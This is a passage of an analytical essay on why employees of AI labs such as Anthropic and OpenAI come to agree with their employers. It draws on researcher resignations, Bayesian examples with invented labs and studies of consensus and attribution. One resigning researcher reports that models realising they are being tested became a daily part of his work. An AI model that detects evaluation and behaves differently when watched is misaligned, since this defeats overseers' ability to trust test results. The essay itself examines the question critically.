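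If the job had started to change his mind, the change would most likely show in how he treats authoritarian governments. In November he expected to put more emphasis on misalignment, relative to threats like AI-powered authoritarianism, than his new colleagues did. In the 2026 essay, one of his main concerns about slowing down is that democracies might unwisely lose ground to authoritarian regimes, and he says such trade-offs could sometimes outweigh a significant remaining risk from misaligned AI. That could be a small move towards Anthropic's outlook. It could also just come from writing a long essay about the costs and benefits of slowing down, and he had already mentioned one of the main costs, concentrated power, in November.

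Elsewhere in the essay, however, Carlsmith questions an argument labs often use to justify racing, that their rivals will race regardless. In his example, the risk of extinction is 50% if your country builds superintelligence first, 60% if a rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. If the rival rushes, you have a reason to rush too. But if the rival holds back, rushing adds 40 points to the risk, so both countries may prefer to hold back as long as each expects the other to. He warns that assuming the rival will rush can make it come true. An employee who was gradually absorbing the usual case for racing would be unlikely to stress this.

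His history so far mostly fits self-selection, and he seems to have kept both his agreement and his disagreements with Anthropic after joining. But the comparison covers only the early part of his time there, and the two pieces are about different subjects. He also showed the November post to Anthropic's communications staff before publishing it, so even the "before" record was not fully independent of the company. His answers to the November questions after two or three years would reveal more, especially his answer on whether Anthropic is good for the world.

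### Jacob Coxon's two employers

Jacob Coxon, best known as the researcher who quit Anthropic, told Axios that he had been there for only four months. Most of his three years of lab work was therefore at OpenAI, so his warning is at least as much an OpenAI case as an Anthropic one.

He left two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested in November. If his beliefs had depended on money, he would probably have stayed until then. He also said that neither company was acting responsibly, even though he still owned shares in OpenAI. Giving up money is good evidence that he was sincere, though it doesn't show that he was right.

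Coxon said his breaking point was the pressure to win combined with models that were becoming harder to monitor. Models that realise they are being tested had gone from science fiction to a daily part of his work. He seems to have been persuaded by evidence, in a direction no employer would choose. He had signed the July statement on pacing AI while he worked at Anthropic, so he was not hiding all of his concern. But there is no comparable public record of what he thought when he started at OpenAI. If he was already very worried then, the evidence may have changed his decision about where to work more than it changed his beliefs.

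He also told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he feared that the pressure to race would make it cut corners later. He resigned over where he thought the company was heading, and much of the evidence for that judgement was already public.

Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks backed parts of Coxon's warning while still working at Anthropic. Nolan reports that Marks added that companies keep building partly because of commercial pressure. But Nolan quotes neither of them endorsing Coxon's harshest claim, that Anthropic was not acting responsibly. They may have been reluctant to say this about their employer, or they may think it is false, which would help explain why they still work there.

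*A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic* (Revkin, 2026) reproduces the full resignation post, in which Coxon wrote that many executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding words for the press, but that he had heard the same people express fear in private. If so, the labs' public statements understate how worried their leaders are, whereas critics often suspect the labs of exaggerating the danger for publicity. This is one man's report of private conversations, and someone who is frightened may remember frightened remarks best.

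Tomek Korbak publicly criticised OpenAI in September, while he still worked there, and co-wrote an open letter after his dismissal. An outsider who read only the letter might assume that he had kept quiet as an employee, so records of what people say during a job matter too.

### Doubts that came before the exit

Ivan Vendrov held a junior role at Anthropic from about October 2022 to May 2023, when the company had around forty staff. Vendrov (2026), in *Some Memories of Early Anthropic*, recalls that by November he doubted that its approach to alignment would work on much stronger models. He was also disappointed that the company was pursuing what he considered boring commercial uses, such as automating customer support. He set these doubts aside because his colleagues were brilliant and he knew from earlier research that he was too fond of his own grand theories. In December a friend told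 him that he was obviously unhappy. He agreed, but thought he needed better arguments, because he could not win any of his debates with colleagues.

This doesn't fit neatly into any row of the table. Vendrov remembers the leadership as very responsive to criticism, so fear doesn't seem to be the main reason he kept quiet. His colleagues out-argued him without persuading him, and he took that as a reason to distrust his own judgement. Deferring like this is often sensible for a junior employee. But if many people at a lab do it, the staff will look more convinced than they are, even if nobody would be punished for disagreeing.

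Staff had joined for different reasons. Vendrov describes a lunch at which someone said they were all there because they were worried about existential risk. A teammate replied that some of them just thought the technology was cool. After an awkward pause, the conversation moved on.

Vendrov wrote this account more than three years later, mostly from memory, but he quotes a few journal entries from the time. In one, he fears a world full of AI assistants that behave like the timid bureaucrats he thought Anthropic was creating. That entry is much stronger evidence that he had doubts early on than his memory of the lunch is of what anyone there believed.

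His present criticism is different, though. In the ironically titled *Anthropic are the Good Guys*, Vendrov (2026) argues that the company takes almost any opportunity to gain power as long as it can still see itself as better than its rivals. He also says that it has made serious sacrifices and that many people there sincerely pursue the good. He knew when he worked there that its policy team wanted to become the US government's most trusted adviser on AI, but he may not have objected to this in 2023, so the journal entry doesn't show that he was holding back this particular criticism.

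Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's safeguards research team, left in February 2026 after two years. In his resignation letter, *Why I Left Anthropic* (Sharma, 2026), he thanked his colleagues warmly but wrote that he had repeatedly seen, in himself, the company and society, how hard it was to let values govern actions. He had set out his concerns in more detail in two internal documents, one about transparency and accountability inside the company. He would have liked to publish them, but confidentiality agreements prevented him.

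So Sharma's criticism existed before he left, and some colleagues had presumably read it, but the public still can't. To an outsider, someone who is willing to disagree but bound by a contract looks much like someone who has been chilled. The documents would also show how serious the disagreement was, which is hard to judge from the letter.

### Seeing it only afterwards

Shaya Zarkesh joined Anthropic in October 2024 to research how to train models to use computers, and later led a team that built internal research infrastructure. He joined largely because he believed the company's founding idea, that the world would be better off if people who understood AI's dangers were among those developing it. He quit around August 2026, partly because he was no longer confident that Anthropic's existence had made the world better.

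Three months later, Zarkesh (2026) wrote in *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* that he had not fully appreciated the extent of his own motivated reasoning until he left Anthropic. While he still worked there, he had begun to doubt that the company was doing good.

He says Anthropic justifies building frontier AI largely by its distrust of others to lead. Thinking better of OpenAI would weaken this justification, so the company has a reason to keep thinking badly of its rivals. He sees the same bias in individuals. People who see themselves as altruists find it very uncomfortable to consider that their work may be harmful, and thinking badly of competitors helps them avoid the thought. The bias is harder to notice when they are surrounded by intelligent, well-meaning people who share it.

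Other former staff have described something similar. Coxon told Axios that paranoia about OpenAI and China sometimes seemed excessive and could help justify pushing ahead. Vendrov thinks Anthropic judges itself by whether it looks worse than Sam Altman. The three left at different times, so they are probably not all describing one bad year. But Coxon's warning was famous by the time the other two published, and all three could have picked up the idea from the same critics. Anthropic's staff might also have an incentive to distrust OpenAI and still be right to do so.

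Zarkesh's account fits the experiments on motivated belief, in which people came to believe the side they had been told to argue for. In the comments on Carlsmith's November post, an Anthropic employee who owned shares wrote that they almost never noticed the money affecting their decisions, and thought that people's social and professional surroundings distorted their thinking far more. Someone replied that not noticing an influence is poor evidence that it isn't there. Zarkesh's experience supports both comments, because he blames identity and colleagues more than money and says he didn't see the full effect at the time.

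New information could also explain much of Zarkesh's change of mind. After he left, he had hundreds of conversations with people at other labs, AI safety researchers and journalists. OpenAI also published closely guarded data on how quickly its models were improving, which he considers an act of good faith towards its competitors. An unbiased Anthropic employee might have thought better of OpenAI after seeing that data.

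One way to separate the two explanations is to check which of his reasons were already available to him while he worked at Anthropic. The company dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally under certain conditions while he was still there. If that began to trouble him seriously only after he left, something about the job had probably made it easier to accept. OpenAI's disclosure came after he left, so it can't be evidence of earlier bias.

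His new surroundings may have influenced him too. If two years among people who distrust OpenAI can skew someone's judgement, three months among Anthropic's critics and competitors might skew it too far the other way. People who change their minds also tend to describe their former selves as blind. For now, Zarkesh's letter is good evidence that a thoughtful employee can later see his sincere agreement as partly the result of motivated reasoning, but weaker evidence of how much that reasoning affected his views.

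### Leaving without falling out

Many people who leave a company still think well of it. *Saying Goodbye*, a farewell note first posted inside Anthropic, praises the company's culture, values and dedication to its mission. The writer, who seems to have worked on Anthropic's brand and website, was leaving after two years because of burnout.

This fits self-selection or persuasion, since the writer still approved of the employer after deciding to leave. But it is a last-day note to colleagues, and most people are kind in those. A similar note written a year later would be better evidence.

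Joe Benton, who left Anthropic's safety team in late August 2026 to join METR, agrees with many of his former colleagues that the systems they were building are dangerous. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) wrote that many of the people he had worked with were terrified of those systems. He also vouched for the sincerity of the warning about extinction from Hubinger, his former manager, pointing out that Hubinger had worked on the problem for almost a decade, since long before anyone got rich from language models.

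That detail suggests that Hubinger's worry came before both the job and the money. Benton's view of the danger doesn't seem to have depended on his employer either, as he still holds it. He seems to have agreed with the labs throughout that AI is dangerous, but he disagrees with them about what should follow. He doesn't think the public can rely on the companies to manage the danger out of sight, and he wants them to disclose more about their progress and incidents and to accept independent checks.

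### Why leavers can mislead

People who leave are not typical of those who stay, and Zarkesh says that few people leave Anthropic. Those who leave in protest are much better known than others who leave. Coxon's post got 159 million views, according to Newton. Sharma had only wanted to say goodbye, but received invitations from podcasts and news programmes. At least three other Anthropic employees left around the same time as Sharma, and VKTR's *A World in Peril* covers them in a few sentences. One went to OpenAI, and two said they wanted to start something new.

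Suppose 50 people leave a lab in a year, five of them in protest. If reporters cover four of the protests and two of the other 45 departures, two-thirds of the departures the public hears about are protests, compared with a tenth of all departures.

Journalists and former employers can also change a leaver's message. Sharma had written about how hard it is to live by one's values, but The Decoder turned this into a claim that the values were getting worse in its headline, *Anthropic's head of Safeguards Research warns of declining company values on departure*. Dario Amodei told a television interviewer that Coxon's concerns were not primarily about Anthropic. According to *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026), Coxon rejected this almost immediately. So8res is the forum name of Nate Soares, a longstanding critic of the labs. It is safer to read what leavers wrote than other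 people's accounts of what they meant.

Leavers' knowledge also goes out of date quickly. *Saying Goodbye* is by someone who, after only two years at Anthropic, had been there longer than 86.5% of its full-time staff. Vendrov remembers a company that fitted on two floors, and says he has very little idea what happens there now.

Contracts and shares can affect what people say long after they leave. Some former OpenAI staff signed non-disparagement terms, and ordinary confidentiality rules also influence which stories people tell. Vendrov chose emotional moments partly because sharing them wouldn't break the spirit of his agreements, so readers learn more about his sleepless nights than about the research that worried him. Former staff who still own shares lose money if their criticism hurts the company, so their criticism is more credible and their silence or praise is less informative.

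A new job brings new incentives. Benton called for independent assessments, which are the kind of work that METR, his new employer, does. He may well have joined METR because he already believed in that work, which would be self-selection again. Dylan Scandinaro, the safety researcher who moved from Anthropic to OpenAI, wrote on leaving that AI's potential benefits and its risks of extreme harm were both great. Staff at either company could comfortably say that, so we can infer little from it about what he thinks of either.

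Even people who are trying to be honest can misremember what they thought. Someone who resigned on principle may remember their doubts as earlier and clearer than they were, and someone who left happily may forget a bad month. Carlsmith's post and Vendrov's journal entries were written at the time, so they are better evidence than longer accounts written afterwards.

New recruits could create such a record themselves. Before their first day, they could write down what they think of the lab and its rivals and what would make them resign, then give the page to a friend outside the industry. They could answer the same questions again from time to time during the job and after they leave. The prospective Anthropic employee who predicted in August that selection and discussion would mostly explain their future views could test the prediction this way.

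## How much should outsiders trust staff agreement, and why do they confuse its causes?

Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 50% chance that a lab's safety plan is adequate, and a randomly chosen employee says it is. How much this should change the outsider's estimate depends on how often employees would say the same about an inadequate plan.

An outsider should give an employee's agreement very different weight at each of the three invented labs. Suppose Birch's staff came to agree with the company because of evidence, and an employee there backs the plan 88% of the time if it is adequate and 44% of the time if it isn't. Agreement is then twice as likely if the plan is adequate, so one employee's agreement raises the odds that it is adequate from even to 2 to 1, or 67%. Alder hires people who already agree, so an employee backs the plan 88% of the time either way and the outsider learns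 nothing. At Cedar, pressure raises the two rates to 90% and 80%, and one employee's agreement raises the chance that the plan is adequate from 50% to only 53%.

| Lab | Staff agree if the plan is adequate | Staff agree if it is inadequate | Chance it is adequate after one agreement | Chance after one dissent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birch (evidence) | 88% | 44% | 67% | 18% |
| Alder (selection) | 88% | 88% | 50% | 50% |
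| Cedar (pressure) | 90% | 80% | 53% | 33% |

At Cedar, a public dissent shifts the outsider's estimate by 17 points and an endorsement shifts it by only three, because staff there endorse almost anything.

Motivated belief works much like selection, so agreement like Tom's, which came from presenting the plan to customers, shouldn't move anybody far.

Outsiders rarely know which kind of lab they are dealing with. If all three kinds are equally likely, one employee's agreement should raise their estimate from 50% to about 56%.

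It can help to ask staff whether they have changed their minds. Suppose everyone who joins a lab supports its plan, and 2% turn against it within a year if it is adequate, but 10% do if it isn't. If an outsider initially thinks the plan is 50% likely to be adequate, hearing from one employee who still supports it after a year should raise that estimate to only 52%, while hearing from one who has turned against it should lower it to 17%.

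### Colleagues are not independent witnesses

Ten endorsements from Birch would justify doubling the odds ten times, to 1,024 to 1, only if the ten people had formed their views independently. Colleagues rarely do, because they read the same test reports and hear the same arguments.

Suppose everyone's view of the plan depends on one internal report. The report reaches the right conclusion 80% of the time, and each employee interprets it correctly 90% of the time. The first endorsement raises the outsider's estimate from 50% to 74%, and a second raises it to 79%. Even if another 1,000 employees agree, the estimate can't pass 80%, because nearly all of them would be wrong if the report were wrong. If an outside team ran its own test, as reliable as the report, and reached the same conclusion, the estimate would rise from 80% to 94%. Evaluators who run their own tests, as METR has sometimes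 done, therefore add more evidence than evaluators who only read the lab's results.

The philosopher Alvin Goldman described an extreme case in which a group blindly follows a guru, so the disciples' agreement adds no evidence beyond the guru's word. Miller, in *When is consensus knowledge based?* (2013), accepts the point but thinks it a mistake to demand complete independence. People who argue with one another and divide up the work can catch errors that each would have missed alone. An employee who agrees with a report after rechecking its calculations is a partly independent witness, unlike one who trusts its author.

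### When does consensus indicate knowledge?

Miller asks when outsiders who can't check a claim themselves can infer from experts' agreement that the experts know it's true. He answers that knowledge has to be the best explanation of the agreement. He gives three conditions that together make this likely, and each is a matter of degree.

The first condition, social calibration, is that the people who agree share standards of evidence and mean roughly the same thing by what they say. Miller's counterexample is a 1994 United Nations conference on population, which by one account reached consensus largely by leaving terms such as "reproductive rights" open to interpretation. Staff who all call their lab "responsible" may be doing the same if some mean it is safe enough and others mean it is better than its rivals.

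The second condition is apparent consilience of evidence, meaning that several kinds of evidence seem to support the conclusion and nobody is ignoring or suppressing evidence against it. For a safety plan, these might include tests of the model, outsiders' attempts to break the safeguards and the record of past incidents. Anthropic's judgement in early 2026 about whether its model could automate research met this condition poorly, because it relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff.

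The third condition is social diversity. Miller imagines varied studies that all find that passive smoking doesn't cause lung cancer. A reader then discovers that tobacco companies helped fund all of them. The funding may now explain the studies' agreement better than the facts do. A lab's staff all depend on the same company for their pay, so their agreement fails this condition even if they have looked at many kinds of evidence. It would be more convincing if academics, regulators and staff at rival labs agreed too.

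Unrelated biases can push people in the same direction. For about 30 years from the mid-1950s, scientists wrongly agreed that excess acid caused stomach ulcers. An influential paper seemed to have ruled out bacteria, physiologists thought the stomach was too acidic for bacteria to survive, and drug companies had little to gain from a cure that patients would need only once. Barry Marshall, who later shared a Nobel prize for showing that bacteria were responsible, resorted to infecting himself to make the case. At a lab, an engineer with shares, a researcher who fears a rival taking the lead and a newcomer who trusts them both could all reach the same wrong conclusion for different reasons.

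Experts can also agree in public for reasons that have little to do with the truth. In 1956 leading American geneticists wrote a joint report on atomic radiation that hid major disagreements about safe doses. They worried that physicists would otherwise take over the subject and doubted that the public could cope with uncertainty. Safety researchers who want executives to listen to them might have similar reasons to hide their disagreements.

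Unanimity is a little suspicious. Miller points out that if each of 100 people has a 95% chance of accepting a claim, the chance that all 100 accept it is close to zero (about 0.6%, if they judge independently). At a lab of 1,000 people, evidence alone would be unlikely to convince everyone, so if nobody visibly dissents, some people are probably keeping quiet.

Miller had in mind scientific communities, whose members can usually test one another's claims. Nobody can yet test a claim about controlling superintelligence, so a consensus on that subject would deserve less trust even if it met all three conditions.

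### Hearing belief in constrained speech

Outsiders have to start from what staff say, and people are not very good at allowing for the pressures on a speaker, even pressures they know about.

Jones and Harris (1967), in *The Attribution of Attitudes*, gave 51 American students a short essay about Fidel Castro's Cuba, supposedly another student's exam answer. Some essays defended Castro and others attacked him. Some students saw an exam question that let the writer choose a side, while others saw one that assigned the side. The students then estimated the writer's true attitude on a scale from 10 (strongly against Castro) to 70 (strongly in favour).

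When the writers had chosen their side, readers rated Castro's defenders at 59.6 on average and his critics at 17.4. When readers knew that the side had been assigned in an exam, the essay should have revealed very little about the writer's views, but they still rated the defenders at 44.1 and the critics at 22.9, a gap about half as large.

Inattention doesn't seem to explain this. In a second experiment, readers recognised that a debater with an assigned side had very little choice, but they still took the speech as a guide to the debater's beliefs. Having readers first write in support of an assigned position themselves didn't help. A third experiment found the same effect with recorded speeches about racial segregation. According to Carleton College, researchers went on replicating it for more than 30 years.

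The readers' inference may have been partly reasonable. Jones and Harris suggest that a competent essay shows that its writer knows the arguments, which is some evidence that the writer sympathizes with them. People who argue for an assigned side also start to believe it, as the study of debating competitions found.

The constraints on lab staff are vaguer than an exam question, so they are probably easier to overlook. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind described some of them in a forum debate in 2025. He guessed that large companies let staff speak to journalists partly because they trust them not to say anything that would make a damaging headline, and he said that press offices often require the right to edit podcasts. In interviews that aren't purely technical, he says only true things but avoids subjects on which he can't say anything worthwhile. Such an interview can leave too cheerful an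 impression even if every sentence in it is sincere, and he accepted that a viewer who assumed he was speaking freely could draw the wrong conclusions.

Reluctance can reveal more about a person's views than compliance. Jones and Harris had readers rate debaters' true attitudes to Castro, with higher scores meaning more support. Readers gave a debater 33 for a balanced speech when the instructions were to defend Castro, and about 40 for the same speech when the instructions were to attack him. Faint praise from an employee on an occasion that calls for enthusiasm may likewise reveal more than a full endorsement.

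Observers' own beliefs seem to matter too. In two groups who read an assigned pro-Castro essay, 17 people in all, those more favourable to Castro tended to think the writer was too. The pattern disappeared among eight others who first had to write a pro-Castro speech themselves, so the evidence is only suggestive. But a similar habit could explain much of the argument about labs. A critic who finds a lab's position absurd can hardly imagine an intelligent person sincerely holding it, so fear or money seems the obvious explanation for staff agreement, while a supporter who finds the position sensible takes that agreement as confirmation from well-informed people.

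### What staff said when critics asked

The 2025 debate began when Bagiński and Buteau called on worried lab staff to back a ban publicly. They also urged the wider community to be deeply sceptical of the motives of people who joined a lab and did not publicly support one. Several people at labs replied, and no single explanation fits all their replies.

Nanda disagreed with the proposed statement. He thought a ban was politically unrealistic, and he did not believe that alignment was so hard that every plan short of a ban was doomed. He wrote that critics should "remember that disagreement is also a plausible hypothesis" before assuming corruption. But he added that even if he had agreed, a public statement would either have gone unnoticed or reduced his influence inside the company. His disagreement and his doubts about speaking publicly were each enough to keep him from making the statement.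 Changing his mind or removing the risk to his influence would not, on its own, have changed what he said, so there is no good answer to which reason "really" explains his position.

One participant opposed both a ban and a pause but supported an OpenAI employee's right to call for coordination. Another thought a pause would be more useful later, once there was better evidence of misalignment, and feared that early calls for one would use up political support. The Anthropic employee who favoured a long moratorium said that expressing such views inside the company had not caused much trouble, but did not expect the same at other labs.

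Some silence comes from fear, which may be out of proportion to the danger. A former employee of OpenAI and DeepMind recalled "a vague miasma of fear" about speaking publicly, especially at OpenAI, though in hindsight there was often nothing concrete to fear. At one point they hardly cared whether they stayed at OpenAI, but were still scared of making people angry enough to fire them.

The participants disagreed about what counted as agreement. leogao wrote that racing to build superintelligence before anyone knew how to make it safe seemed really bad, and wished that everyone could coordinate not to. Some readers took this as support for stopping the race now. Nanda thought the words were also compatible with continuing for now and stopping later if necessary, although he knew that leogao's own views were stronger. Miller's first condition is meant to catch this problem.

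Nate Soares accepted that staff might have honest reasons for holding back, but thought the public would still be misled. Policymakers look to people at the labs to judge whether the danger is real. If those people never say they would rather everyone stopped, policymakers may conclude that nothing much is wrong. That is a strong argument for speaking up, but it applies only to staff who would rather everyone stopped.

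The proposed norm could also distort what staff say. If the community treats silence as a sign of bad motives, some people will make the statement to keep their friends' respect. Suppose 90% of the safety staff who believe the statement would make it, and so would 60% of those who don't. If a listener initially thought there was a 50% chance that a particular person believed it, hearing that person say it would raise the chance to only 60%. Buteau replied that he did not want anyone to say things they did not believe, but the norm would put pressure on them whatever he intended.

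People who face no pressure from a lab also decline to sign statements they agree with. *Reasons to sign a statement to ban superintelligence* describes a statement circulated mostly among safety researchers outside frontier labs, some of whom agreed with it but would not sign. Critics who attribute every missing signature at a lab to fear of the employer overlook the reasons these people had for not signing.

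A company's position can also change while its staff's views stay the same. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic calls for global pause in AI development before humans lose control* (2026) reported that in June 2026 Anthropic called for a globally coordinated way to slow or temporarily pause frontier development. Futurism quotes the company as saying it would be good for the world "to have the option". An Anthropic employee who says so today is repeating company policy. An outsider's count of dissenters could therefore fall after the announcement even if nobody had changed their mind or become afraid to speak.

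### Critics select themselves too

Philosophers have had a similar argument about religion. A survey by Helen De Cruz indicated that most specialists in the philosophy of religion believe in God, which raised the question of whether everyone else should defer to them. The main reply, according to exapologist's *Interesting Discussion of the Results of Helen de Cruz's Recent Survey* (2012), was that self-selection, motivated reasoning and confirmation bias might explain the agreement. In *Diagnosing Bias in Philosophy of Religion* (2013), Draper and Nichols similarly blamed cognitive biases and group influence for work they considered too partisan.

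This shouldn't reassure non-believers much. In *Religious beliefs and philosophical views*, De Cruz (2018) cites studies in which theists gave higher ratings to arguments for God's existence and atheists gave higher ratings to arguments against it. She also ran an anonymous survey in which philosophers of religion described how factors such as their upbringing had affected their work. She concluded that influences with no bearing on the truth definitely shape their views and, more tentatively, that this should worry us. She thought the survey probably understated the problem, because people don't notice every influence on them and philosophers like to see themselves as rational.

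Critics of AI labs select themselves in much the same way, so an outsider should give unanimity at a group that campaigns against the labs about as little weight as unanimity at Alder. Few critics have millions of dollars in shares at stake, but they do have friends, donors and reputations that depend on their views.

Discovering that selection produced a view is a reason to check it again, not to believe the opposite. De Cruz discusses the philosopher G. A. Cohen's observation that most Oxford graduate students of his generation accepted a certain distinction in the philosophy of language, while most of their Harvard counterparts rejected it. An Oxford student who noticed this had reason to re-examine the arguments, but not to switch to Harvard's side. Staff at OpenAI and Anthropic are in the same position if they suspect they would have held the views of the other company's staff had they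 taken a job there.

### How the causes feed one another

The explanations are also easy to confuse because one can turn into another. In a lab with 100 staff, 60 might agree with the company, ten might doubt it openly and 30 might be afraid to voice their doubts. Public agreement would then be 90%, and 30 points of that would come from silence.

Over the next two years, 20 of the silent doubters give up and leave. The lab looks united from the outside, so it mostly attracts people who agree with it, including 15 of the 20 replacements. Private agreement is now 75%. The remaining silent doubters and the five new ones rarely hear anyone argue against the company, and ten of them sincerely come to agree with it. Private agreement reaches 85%, while public agreement is still 90%.

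An anonymous survey at this stage would find only five points of hidden disagreement, and the four-part split of the gap would attribute most of the change to hiring, departures and changed minds. Yet fear of speaking started the process and may be as strong as ever. It is now hard to detect because it has driven away most of the people it used to silence.

Outsiders can set off a similar process. If critics treat everyone at a lab as captured or cowardly, worried researchers may refuse to work there, a refusal one participant in the 2025 debate recommended. The lab's staff would then become less worried on average, which the critics could take as further proof of capture. Soares thought alignment researchers resigning together might at least alert policymakers. Nanda doubted it, partly because companies could present much of their ordinary work training models to behave well as alignment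 research. If he is right, a mass resignation would mainly leave the lab with fewer doubters.

### Matching the remedy to the cause

If selection explains most of the agreement at a lab, the lab needs to hear from people it would not normally attract. It could hire only so many of them, because few people who think a company should not exist will apply to it, and it could hardly function if most of its staff thought so. Outside review is easier to arrange, but if the reviewers all come from the same circles as the lab's safety team, the lab will have repeated the selection. Engineers from other dangerous industries and academics who doubt the lab's basic assumptions would be useful reviewers.

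If staff say they agree with their lab because of inside knowledge, the lab should publish the evidence that persuaded them. Outsiders can then judge that evidence rather than rely on the agreement. Where publication would be dangerous, outside reviewers can examine the evidence instead.

Motivated belief is harder to correct, because the people affected don't notice it. A lab could rotate staff through the job of arguing against each release, so that self-persuasion would at least work against releases as well as for them.

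Staff who stay silent out of fear need protection, such as binding promises that critics will keep their jobs and shares. The "miasma" the former employee described suggests that promises may not be enough, since people can be afraid without expecting any particular punishment. Seeing respected colleagues disagree in public and suffer no harm might reassure them more. Nanda preferred internal memos and company chat channels to public disagreement. These are less risky for staff and might do more to change a lab's culture, but they would not help outsiders, who can't read them.

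The wrong remedy can make things worse. If Cedar hired 100 more doubters, most would soon learn to keep quiet, and the company could advertise its open-minded hiring. If Alder protected its critics, few would come forward because it employs so few, and the company could then present the lack of criticism as proof that the evidence had convinced everyone.

Protecting staff who speak up is probably the best place to start for an outsider who doesn't know what causes agreement at each lab, because the other remedies partly depend on it. Doubters improve a lab's decisions only if they are willing to speak, and outside reviewers need staff who will tell them what is missing from the documents.
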